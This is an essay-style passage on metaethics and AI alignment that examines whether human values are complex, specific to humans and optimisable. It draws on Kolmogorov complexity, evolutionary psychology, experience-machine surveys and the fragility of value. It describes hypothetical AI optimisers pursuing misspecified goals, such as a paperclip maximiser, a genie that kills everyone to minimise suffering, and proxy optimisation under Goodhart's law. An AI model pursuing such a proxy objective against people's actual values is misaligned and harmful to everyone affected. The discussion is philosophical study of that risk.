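# Whether human values are complex, specific to humans, and something morality can optimise

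## The three claims and the metaethical positions

Value theory is the study of what is good or worth pursuing. Metaethics is the study of the status of moral judgements, including whether "cruelty is wrong" can be true, what would make it true, and why accepting it should move anyone to act. Three claims about value involve both branches. The claims are distinct, but people who accept one often accept the others, especially in writing on artificial intelligence, where a persistent worry is that designers will give a powerful machine a crude description of human values and the machine will then maximise it.

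- **Complexity:** no short description, made without consulting humans, picks out what humans value.
- **Human-dependence:** what is valuable depends on facts about human psychology or human life.
- **Optimisability:** morality has a maximand, a single quantity that agents ought to make as large as possible.

"Short" here refers roughly to the length of the smallest computer program that would do the job. The words "without consulting humans" matter just as much, because they rule out instructions like "Find out what people want and do that", which is brief only because it leaves all the content to be looked up later. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls such instructions "meta" solutions and counts only descriptions that are complete as they stand.

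Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted optimisability and had no use for the other two. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, defined the objectively right act as the one that produces the most happiness on the whole, counting everybody it affects. By the greatest happiness Sidgwick meant the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. His ground for caring about other people's happiness was reason, not human sympathy: if my happiness is a good, Sidgwick argued, the equal happiness of anyone else must be equally desirable. The principle is brief and covers all sentient beings. It does need minds, since Sidgwick could find nothing good out of relation to "some consciousness or feeling", but the minds need not be human. (The contrast draws on only half of Sidgwick. As Skelton (2025), in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, sets out, he also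 argued for rational egoism, and so arrived at what he called a dualism of practical reason.)

W. D. Ross agreed with Sidgwick that basic moral truths hold for everyone and that reflection can reveal them as self-evident. But *The Right and the Good* (1930) replaces Sidgwick's single aim of maximising total good with a list of duties: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. Each duty always counts but can be outweighed, and Ross offered no common scale on which to add them up. A promise can bind even when breaking it would do slightly more good. Ross is harder to place on complexity because his list is short, but he thought that weighing the duties in a particular case took judgement, and nobody knows how long a program would have to be to reproduce that judgement.

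Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, holds all three claims. He thinks that human values are hard to compress, and that the word "right" refers to a standard that human minds embody and other minds need not share. He also treats value as a quantity. An Arbital entry discusses what it would take for a machine to achieve 90%, or even 20%, of the value available. The complexity claim does not require treating value as a quantity, and the same entry allows for a machine that merely does "adequately right things".

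Sidgwick and Ross show that universality does not imply a maximand, and Sidgwick and Yudkowsky show that a maximand can be simple or complex, universal or human. Two more positions are needed to separate complexity from human-dependence. The view that pleasure is the only good, and is good only because humans are built to want it, is simple and human-dependent. A very long list of goods, each of them good whatever any creature is like, would be complex without being human-dependent. Any of these accounts of the good can be combined with a duty to maximise it or with moral rules that limit its pursuit, so all eight combinations of the three claims are possible.

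Although the claims are logically independent, evidence can still connect them. For example, if human values are the product of a long and accidental evolutionary history, one would expect them to be both complex and specific to humans.

### Wanting, welfare, goodness and rightness

The meaning of the three claims depends on what "value" refers to. The word can refer to what people want, which is a matter of psychology, or to what is good for them, which they may not want. It can also refer to what makes the world better or, stretching the word, to which acts are right.

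The claim that human values are complex does not by itself show that goodness is complex. Sidgwick accepted that people want many things and that cultivated persons habitually treat knowledge and art as ends in themselves. But he argued that, on calm reflection, we can justify the importance of these things only by their contribution to happiness, and that common sense praises them roughly in proportion to the pleasure they yield. He even thought it rational to pursue truth or beauty for its own sake, because people who aim only at happiness tend to get less of it. Evidence that human desires are complex would therefore not refute his theory without a further argument that goodness depends on desire. Anyone who draws a conclusion about morality from the complexity claim needs such an argument.

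Human-dependence is almost trivially true of wants. It is also plausible for well-being, since what is good for a person presumably depends on what people are like, much as what is good for a horse depends on what horses are like. The dispute is over whether goodness and rightness also depend on humans.

The problem with optimisability is the step from goodness to rightness. Even if the goodness of outcomes comes in amounts, it does not follow that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Consequentialists add that as a further premise. Sidgwick observed that modern Europeans commonly regard the duty to obey moral rules as absolute without supposing that the whole human good lies in obeying them. The best outcome is also not always best for each person in it. Sidgwick thought it could be reasonable for an individual to give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of others.

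### Four accounts of "cruelty is wrong"

Metaethical theories differ over what a speaker is doing when they utter a moral sentence and what, if anything, makes the sentence true. A useful first division is between cognitivists, who think moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false, and non-cognitivists, who think they are some other state of mind.

Moral realists are cognitivists who hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. On their account, "cruelty is wrong" ascribes a property to cruelty, and cruelty has it. Naturalists among them identify wrongness with some ordinary feature of the world, perhaps a tendency to reduce happiness. They need not claim that "wrong" and "reduces happiness" mean the same thing. Water is H2O, for example, but a competent speaker can still wonder whether it is. Non-naturalists think wrongness is a further property that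 no natural science would recognise, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* points out, they must explain how it fits in with the natural properties and how anyone could learn of it.

Constructivists agree that "cruelty is wrong" can be true, but they think its truth depends on the standpoint of an agent who values or reasons. On this view, cruelty is wrong if rejecting it follows from commitments that such an agent already has. Constructivists disagree about whether every agent has those commitments or only agents with particular values.

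Expressivists think the sentence mainly expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing anything. It might express disapproval of cruelty, or a resolve to avoid it and to blame those who practise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that expressivists therefore have to explain why moral talk looks so much like description and why it obeys the rules of logic.

Error theorists agree with realists that "Cruelty is wrong" ascribes wrongness to cruelty, but they think nothing has that property and conclude that the sentence is untrue. They can still detest cruelty as much as anyone.

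The families also differ in how they connect judgement with action. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging something right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate desire to do what is right, and that a person could lack it. The usual test case is someone who agrees that cruelty is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. An externalist can accept that this person sincerely judges cruelty wrong, but an internalist must deny it. Expressivists can easily explain internalism because they think the judgement is itself a practical attitude. Realists can be internalists or externalists.

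### Orthogonality and the paperclip maximiser

A thought experiment from the AI literature is relevant to these claims, though it settles less than people sometimes suppose. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a very capable artificial agent whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect. Whatever humans care about matters to it only as a means to paperclips. Bostrom uses it to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He leaves open whether an agent with a bizarre goal is fully rational in some richer sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who plans sensibly for his future but never cares about pain that will fall on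 a future Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this man may be irrational without being unintelligent.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment. If aliens offered us vast wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for plans that yield more. Those are ordinary factual questions, and an agent that wanted paperclips could run the same search without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted or defective, and that the only difficulty it faces is making paperclips.

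None of this shows that human values are complex. If the right goal were easy to write down, a benevolent machine might be hardly more complicated than a paperclip maximiser, and both could exist. Arbital therefore presents complexity as a further claim. Complexity does, however, require that not every sufficiently intelligent agent would end up pursuing what humans value. If every such agent did, "whatever a sufficiently intelligent agent pursues" would be a short description of human values.

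Bostrom thinks the paperclip maximiser does not refute moral realism, and he is right about the thesis as he states it. Objective moral facts could exist even if the machine never grasped them, or grasped and ignored them. Arbital goes further and says that the machine does not disagree with us about what ought to be done, because it never considers the question. It computes which actions lead to more paperclips, and its behaviour is not evidence about what is justified. For the same reason, its behaviour is not evidence for human-dependence. A mind can be indifferent to cruelty without cruelty being wrong only relative to minds like ours.

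Orthogonality conflicts with moral realism if moral knowledge motivates every mind that has it. Arbital calls this doctrine "universalist moral internalism", and it is much stronger than ordinary internalism. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know mathematics, and that if it can discover non-natural facts of that kind, it could also discover non-natural moral facts. Even if it could, the discovery would change its conduct only if universalist internalism is true. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* concludes, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the pairings of goals with intelligence. Bostrom's answer is that an agent might reason flawlessly about means while lacking some faculty that full moral understanding requires. The strength of this answer depends on whether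 moral understanding needs its own faculty, and a realist who models moral knowledge on mathematics has some reason to doubt that it does. A realist who is an externalist can accept orthogonality without difficulty.

### How professional philosophers divide

The best figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed it. Most of those invited were in English-speaking countries, and the rest published in English. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so the percentages for a question can add up to more than 100. The table gives the figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for the questions closest to the distinctions above, leaving out people who skipped a question or didn't feel familiar enough with it.

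| Question (number answering) | Option | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics (1,719) | Moral realism | 62.07% | 61.55% |
| | Moral anti-realism | 26.12% | 25.77% |
| | Other | 12.68% | |
| Moral judgment (1,636) | Cognitivism | 69.25% | 68.15% |
| | Non-cognitivism | 20.72% | 19.87% |
| | Other | 11.98% | |
| Moral motivation (1,429) | Internalism | 41.01% | 38.14% |
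| | Externalism | 39.33% | 36.60% |
| | Other | 25.26% | |
| Morality (1,024) | Non-naturalism | 26.56% | 24.22% |
| | Naturalist realism | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| | Constructivism | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| | Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| | Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |
| | Other | 17.87% | |

Realism has a clear majority when respondents choose between two options. On the five-way question, the two realist answers together drew 52% of those who chose a single option. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may mean little, but one possible explanation is that some constructivists call themselves realists when given only two options. The word "realism" is also ambiguous. *I think there's enormous variation in what people mean by "moral realism"* reports evidence that lay people interpret metaethical questions in different ways, and predicts some of the same variation among the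 philosophers who took this survey.

Philosophers are split almost evenly between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. Bourget and Chalmers found that opinion had swung 4.4 points towards externalism in departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, enough to put externalism ahead there, but internalism leads narrowly in the wider sample.

No question in the survey matches any of the three claims about value, but two come close. On well-being, 53.2% favoured an objective list theory, on which several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, compared with 18.6% for desire satisfaction and 12.7% for hedonism or a related view. A majority therefore supports a plural account of welfare, though a list with several items may still be short. In normative ethics, 30.56% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the theory that most naturally treats morality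 as something to maximise, compared with 32.05% for deontology and 36.99% for virtue ethics. Only 21.42% chose consequentialism alone. Most of these philosophers are realists, and most do not favour consequentialism.

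## What it means for values to be complex, and whether they are

Whether human values are complex depends on how short a description of them could be, and computer scientists have a standard measure of that.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed universal computer U, meaning one that can imitate any other computer. In symbols, K(s) = min{|p| : U(p) = s}, where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity, because the program only has to contain the pattern and the number of repetitions. Doubling the string's length adds about one bit to the program. An irregular string like 011001011010110101 may have no description much shorter than itself.

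A string's complexity depends on the computer, but the invariance theorem states that its complexity on any two universal computers differs by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This is because each computer can run a fixed-length translator for the other. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can matter a lot, because the theorem puts no limit on its size, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes. Someone could design a computer with a built-in instruction that prints a full description of human values, which would then have a complexity of only a few bits on that computer. The claim that human values are complex is therefore interesting only for computers that were not designed with such a description built in.

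One can measure the complexity of values by the length of the shortest program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a score for how good it is. A perfectly accurate program would be enormous because it would have to include trivial details such as everyone's taste in breakfast cereal. Arbital's version requires only a description of values that would achieve enough of the available value. This leaves open how fragile value is, meaning how much error the description can contain before most of the value is lost.

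The restriction to descriptions that do not draw on information about humans also has a mathematical counterpart. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* distinguishes the complexity of a string x from its conditional complexity given another string y, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. A fairly short program might be enough to express "do what humans would want on reflection" if its input includes a detailed record of human brains. Human values would then have low complexity given that record, much as the text of a novel has low complexity given a copy of it. The complexity claim concerns programs that receive no such input, so it is compatible with the idea that a machine could learn human values by studying people.

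Arbital also has to restrict computing time. It describes a small program that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one similar to humanity. If the laws of physics are simple, such a program might be short, though it would need enough information to recognise the right species. Strictly speaking, then, human values might have low Kolmogorov complexity even without any human input. Arbital excludes the program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computation and would mistreat the minds it created. The remaining claim is about descriptions that people could feasibly find and use, and "high Kolmogorov complexity" expresses it only approximately.

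### Intrinsic complexity and incompressibility

One part of Arbital's thesis is intrinsic complexity, the claim that value involves many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with a person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person explains that people want true beliefs and real relationships, which raises the question of what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the machine could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

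Arbital admits that this is a poor example, and the example does assume the point at issue, because a hedonist would end the conversation at the wire, or perhaps even at the tiny programs if the programs could feel anything. But it shows what "independent facts" means here.

Incompressibility is the claim that attempts to reduce all these facts to an elegant principle fail. Arbital's examples are Jeremy Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that people ultimately value better compression of what they perceive. Arbital also includes under this heading the claim that no simple instruction would happen to produce very good outcomes. This is a separate claim, because pursuing a goal that misdescribes what people value can still give them much of it, just as a baker who cares only about profit may bake excellent bread.

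According to Arbital, factual reasoning, unlike value, has a simple core, which is preferring hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit trees and notice plots, yet those brains later worked out the motions of the planets. If ethics has no comparable core, someone who learns to act well in familiar situations may go badly wrong in unfamiliar ones. The contrast explains what the thesis predicts, but it is not evidence that ethics lacks a core.

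### Pluralism, uncodifiability and complicated outcomes

Value pluralism, the view that there are several final values that do not reduce to one another, can be a simple theory if it recognises only two goods, each with a one-line definition. A monist theory can be complex if its single good takes a great deal of describing. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, show how this could happen with pleasure. On one account from neuroscience, pleasure is not a sensation but a "gloss" that particular regions of the brain add to sensations. That definition would have to include a good deal of human anatomy. Defining pleasure as any reward signal would be much shorter, but would count a number stored in a simple computer program as pleasure. A hedonist who finds that absurd has to say what else pleasure requires. She also has to say whether two identical minds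 contain twice as much pleasure as one, and whether to aim for the highest total or the highest average. Each answer makes the description longer, though perhaps not by much.

Complexity also differs from what the philosopher John McDowell called uncodifiability. McDowell argued that no set of rules, however long or carefully written, captures what a virtuous person knows about how to live, because applying the rules mechanically would give the wrong answer in some cases. If values are merely complex, a long enough program could get every case right. But values could be uncodifiable in McDowell's sense and still have a finite description, because a program that simulated a virtuous person's finite brain could reproduce her judgements without containing any principle that a person could read and follow.

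Jonathan Dancy's particularism starts from the observation that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Giving somebody pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but not if the pleasure is a sadist's. Dancy concludes that moral thought does not depend on principles. But sensitivity to context does not imply complexity. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, and off otherwise. Whether raising one switch turns the light on depends entirely on the position of the other, but the rule takes only one sentence to state.

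Simple goals can have complicated results. The rules of Go are brief and players want only to win, but the games are so varied that people study them for life. The diversity of human culture is therefore weak evidence that human values are complex, because creatures who wanted nothing but pleasure might also have built cities and written operas. A universe run by a paperclip maximiser might likewise contain intricate machinery, but most people would still think it worthless because they don't care about that kind of intricacy.

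### The counting argument

Arbital's main reason for expecting all reductions to fail is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one in 2ᵏ n-bit strings has a program more than k bits shorter than the string. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives essentially this proof.

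For example, there are 1,024 ten-bit strings but only 255 programs shorter than eight bits, so at least 769 of the strings cannot be compressed by more than two bits. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) makes the general point that more than three quarters of strings compress by at most two bits. Some strings compress far more, since a very short program can print an extremely long string.

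Arbital applies the argument to 1,000-byte strings and states that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them can compress to 990 bytes. This is true but far too weak, because 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) is the bound for saving more than ten bits, and ten bytes are 80 bits. The correct bound is fewer than one in 2⁷⁹, or roughly one in 600 billion trillion. Fewer than one in 10²³⁸³ can compress to ten bytes.

We can infer little about value even from the corrected numbers, because they describe strings drawn at random, with every string equally likely. Almost every conceivable table of planetary positions is incompressible too, yet Newton showed that a short set of laws very nearly generates the real one. The counting argument alone would have led us to conclude that no such laws existed. File compression works for a similar reason, since the texts and photographs people store are not random strings.

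The argument therefore needs the premise that value is more like a random string than like a law of nature. A defender could argue that few possible value systems are simple, so expecting a messy human brain to have simple values is like expecting the air in a room to arrange itself in a regular grid. She could add that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses, helps us discover facts but gives us no reason to expect simple values. But the comparison with air is convincing because we already know how gases behave. Much of mathematics is simple, and we cannot learn from counting strings whether values are more like mathematics or more like air.

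Arbital partly concedes this when it says that definitely establishing the thesis requires a metaethics on which there is no prior reason for morality to be simple. A philosopher who thinks moral truths resemble mathematical ones may believe there is such a reason. The obvious way to assess the narrower claim about what humans want is to examine the process that gave us those wants.

### The evolutionary argument

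Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* begins with the fact that natural selection has a single criterion, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Genes spread if they leave more copies of themselves than rival genes do, whether through an organism's own offspring or its relatives'. In principle, an animal could want only to maximise its fitness. It would eat because it knew that starving animals do not reproduce, and it would have no use for contraception.

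Natural selection did not produce animals that pursue inclusive fitness by reasoning about it, because the brains available to it could not do the reasoning. Nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer, but it cannot foresee any of this. It can enjoy the taste of an apple and learn where to find more. Selection therefore favoured brains with reward signals for things that followed closely from behaviour and had tended to lead to reproduction, such as food, sex, nests, alliances, helping siblings and finding things out.

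Much later, human ancestors acquired a general ability to plan. Rebuilding the brain around the goal of fitness would have required many coordinated changes, and evolution works by small modifications. Using the new ability to pursue existing rewards was much easier. In the essay's phrase, evolution's single goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People now pursue those rewards even when they are no longer connected with reproduction, which is why they use birth control, eat chocolate and listen to recordings of Bach.

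This is a good explanation of why people do not care about fitness as such, and contraception is hard to explain otherwise. It also gives a reason, which the counting argument lacked, to think that many historical accidents shaped human motivation. The result can be described briefly as "whatever helped our ancestors reproduce", but that phrase only points at the content, as "what humans want" does, and a machine would need to know a great deal about ancestral life to fill it in.

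The argument is weaker as evidence that people have many final values, because it relies on reward signals, which a hedonist can also appeal to. If food, friendship and discovery all motivate people by producing the same kind of reward, they may all be means to a single final value. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs to show that people want the friend or the discovery itself and not just the feeling that comes with it, and the evolutionary story does not show this.

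### Whether reflection could simplify complex drives

Even if human drives are numerous and irregular, people do not endorse all of them. Nobody thinks that the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome reveals what they value, or that an ideal description of the good would include exactly how easily someone becomes addicted to gambling. Much of the complexity in human brains could be like this. If a person's real values are the ones she would keep after careful reflection, evidence that her drives are complex does not show that her values are.

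Boredom is a less obvious case. Those who think human values are complex often cite it as something a simple theory would omit, since a world in which people enjoyed the same moment over and over would horrify most of us. But a person can feel boredom without wanting to keep it, and many people wish they were less easily bored. Someone who asks why a world without boredom seems bad may find only a dislike of things that are too easy, and may suspect that this dislike comes from wanting to look like a person who enjoys a challenge. She might then decide that boredom is not worth preserving.

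Defenders of complexity can reply that few people would go so far. Most would refuse to give up their sympathy for others or their love for particular people, and these attachments tend to last because someone who loves her children does not want to stop loving them. But people can be just as unwilling to give up a belief, and we do not usually count that in the belief's favour. Reflection also involves trying to bring order to one's intuitions, so it may be biased towards simple results in a way that random processes are not. Someone who starts with a strong preference for simple principles could end up with simple values even if other people end up with complex ones. Whether reflection would lead everyone to the same values is a further question, but the complexity of human drives does not settle how complex people's values would be after reflection.

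### The case for pleasure alone

The usual evidence for pluralism is the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, friendship, justice, power, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. According to Arbital, the items do not reduce to one another, and the whole list would not fit into a page of computer code.

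The important part of Arbital's argument is that words like "friendship" do not seem to have short definitions that separate the valuable instances from the worthless ones. The number of items matters less, because some of them overlap and several dozen words would make a short program if each had a short definition.

A hedonist would explain Frankena's list differently. Bentham, who thought that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves, made his own catalogue of pleasures, which included those of skill, friendship, reputation and power. On this view, Frankena listed the things that humans reliably enjoy, and a single principle explains why each is on the list. That principle also explains how people can compare an afternoon with a friend to an afternoon of study, which the list alone does not. Sidgwick's hedonism already allows that people pursue knowledge for its own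 sake, so the fact that they do is no objection to it. But if people do want knowledge for its own sake, then what humans want is plural even if only pleasure is good.

Arbital answers the reduction by looking for a third alternative. Giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, so someone with limited power who cared only about happiness might well promote freedom. With more power, she would look for better ways to produce happiness and eventually settle on a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, with no freedom. If we object to that outcome, we did not want freedom only as a means to happiness. The same test works for the other items on the list.

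Muehlhauser and Helm apply a similar test to several theories by imagining an all-powerful genie that carries out instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating its most pleasurable experience. If told to minimise suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude from our reaction to the first case that pleasure is not all we value.

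These examples do show that pleasure does not require freedom or friendship. A hedonist can accept that, and say that the tiny minds would be having a better time than any human ever has. She might explain our distaste by pointing out that we picture the scene from outside, where it looks monotonous, and that in our own lives pleasure has come from friends and achievements. The examples also cover only three of the many simple theories that someone might propose, and defeating those three is not much evidence about the rest.

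### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life and expected most people to refuse. If they refuse a life that would feel better, they seem to care about something other than how life feels.

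Several philosophers have since put this choice to people. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed it by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. There were three groups of 24 students. One group was told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third was told nothing about their real life.

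*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's scenario on 79 people and gave others a story about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all the stranger's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) adapted this story for 81 people so that both lives would be equally happy. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with less invasive options, including a pill. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) put a tidier version of Nozick's question to 140 Americans, and asked another 101 to suppose that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own.

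| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers 2013 | Enter, in Nozick's scenario | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter, in a short version | 29% |
| Weijers 2018 | Enter, in a tidier version | 42% |
| Weijers 2018 | Enter, when friends and family have entered their own | 68% |
| de Brigard | Stay; real life is in prison | 87% |
| de Brigard | Stay; nothing known about real life | 46% |
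| de Brigard | Stay; real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers 2013 | For a stranger; the machine is far more enjoyable | 55% |
| Rowland | For a stranger; both lives are equally happy | 10% |

De Brigard attributed his results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People in reality want to stay there, but they are much more willing to live in a machine if they imagine they are already in one. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this kind of explanation and adds that people may be averse to risk.

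His data are limited, however, because in a group of 24 students the difference between 46% and 50% is one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* mentions only the 13% who chose reality, which makes the reversal look enormous, but that figure comes from the group who would have woken up in prison. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported all three results, and in the other two groups at least half chose reality. Staying may also not be irrational, since, as Basil Smith has argued, someone who leaves the machine loses the people and places she knows.

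Weijers's surveys suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Choices in his two main scenarios differed by about 40 percentage points. He attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to neutralising the status quo. Many people also did not accept the terms of the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine did so for reasons such as doubting that it would work. Professional philosophers seem no better at accepting the terms. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made such mistakes, compared with 39% of other people.

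These findings undermine the claim that almost everyone rejects the machine, but they support hedonism less than they seem to. Rowland points out that someone can value both pleasure and reality and still choose the machine when it offers much more pleasure. De Brigard's students chose as one would expect if many of them valued both, since 87% preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco. To find out whether reality matters to people at all, one has to hold pleasure constant. When Rowland did so, 73 of his 81 respondents chose reality for the stranger, and seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

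The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rowland's study badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. This is too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that respondents gave up nothing by choosing reality, so even a faint preference for it, or a lingering suspicion of machines, would have been enough to decide their choice. Weijers calls this the "freebie problem". Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it does not show how much.

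In Weijers's 2018 surveys, acceptance of the experience machine rose from 42% to 68% when respondents supposed that their friends and family had entered machines of their own. Weijers infers that reality loses much of its appeal without existing relationships. This counts against the idea that people value reality as such, but it doesn't support hedonism. In both versions, the machine supplied convincing and even improved copies of the people one loves, so those who would enter only after their families had gone apparently wanted the originals. Some of them may have been thinking of their duties, though Weijers asked them to ignore the effects on others. If they weren't, they value particular people as well as pleasant experiences, and Frankena's list includes affection and friendship.

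Nozick's argument against hedonism has to move from the premise that people value reality to the conclusion that reality is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents that step as an inference to the best explanation, and hedonists attack it by offering other explanations. The claim that human wants are plural does not need this step. It requires only that some people would want more than pleasant experience after correcting for bias and misunderstanding, which the surveys make likely. The surveys do not measure how long a description of those wants would be. The phrase "pleasure, and the company of the people one actually loves" is short, but nobody has yet written a program that specifies its meaning for a machine.

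## Whether losing one value would lose most of the value

If human values are complex, any written description of them will probably leave something out. How much this matters depends on whether value is fragile, meaning that optimising for a slightly wrong description would lose most of the value. Yudkowsky makes a strong form of this claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009), writing that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits its goals in detail from human morality.

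The essay supports this with imaginary minds that each lack one element of human values. One has nearly all human values but no equivalent of boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another is in effect its own experience machine, enjoying the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission would lose most of the value, not that every omission would.

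Even if human values are complex, it does not follow that losing one would lose most of the value. A collector might want ten thousand particular stamps and value each one equally, whatever else is in the album. A full description of what she wants would be very long, but if a dealer forgot one stamp, she would lose only 0.01% of the value. Someone who wants a left shoe and a right shoe, and has no use for either alone, has much simpler wants, but would lose all of the value if either shoe were forgotten.

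### Five goods and one unit of resources

Suppose there are five goods, say pleasure, knowledge, friendship, beauty and freedom, and one unit of resources to divide among them. An optimiser whose objective omits freedom gives a quarter of the resources to each of the other four goods and none to freedom.

If total value is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, the optimiser's division yields zero, because one of the factors is zero. If total value is the sum of the square roots, √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ + √x₄ + √x₅, the best division gives each good a fifth and yields 5√(1/5), or about 2.24. The optimiser's division yields 4√(1/4) = 2.0, which is 89% of that. How much value the same mistake loses therefore depends on how the goods combine.

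The results are different again if the optimiser knows about freedom but gives it too little, dividing the rest equally among the other four.

| Share given to freedom | Value kept if value is a product | Value kept if value is a sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the best share) | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 80% | 99% |
| 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 0% | 0% | 89% |

Even when value is a product, halving the resources for one good reduces it by only a fifth. Yudkowsky's examples all leave something out entirely, the kind of error that makes value look most fragile.

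The sum of square roots limits the loss from neglecting one good partly because that good can contribute no less than zero. Other things, such as suffering, can contribute negative value. An optimiser that ignored suffering might create a great deal of it, and could then destroy more value than the other goods supplied, even if values add up. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world, resources are limited, and a machine's objective includes only some of those attributes. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising such an objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. They also show that she can do better if she can revise the objective over time.

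### Organic unities

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value is not the sum of the values of their parts. His best-known example is the awareness of a beautiful object. Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives and bare consciousness each have little value, but that someone's awareness of beauty has a great deal.

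Two of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds are like the halves of this example. One feels as if it is making discoveries but makes none, and the other makes real discoveries without experiencing them. Anyone who agrees that a future with either mind alone would be nearly worthless, and that a future with real discoveries and people to enjoy them would be wonderful, is treating discovery and experience as parts of an organic unity.

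Moore's principle allows value to be fragile but doesn't show that it is, since it only denies that values always add up. Goods can also substitute for one another. For example, losing music matters less to someone who still has painting. Frankena listed the things people value without giving a formula for combining them, so his list is compatible with either calculation above. Our judgements about individual lives suggest that value is fragile with respect to a few conditions and fairly robust with respect to the rest. A life without music or adventure can still be excellent, but a life without any consciousness seems to be worth nothing to the one who lives it. A designer would be unlikely to forget a condition as important as consciousness, but could easily define it badly.

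### How optimisation separates a proxy from its target

A description can mention everything people value and still go wrong by using a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for some of it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most here.

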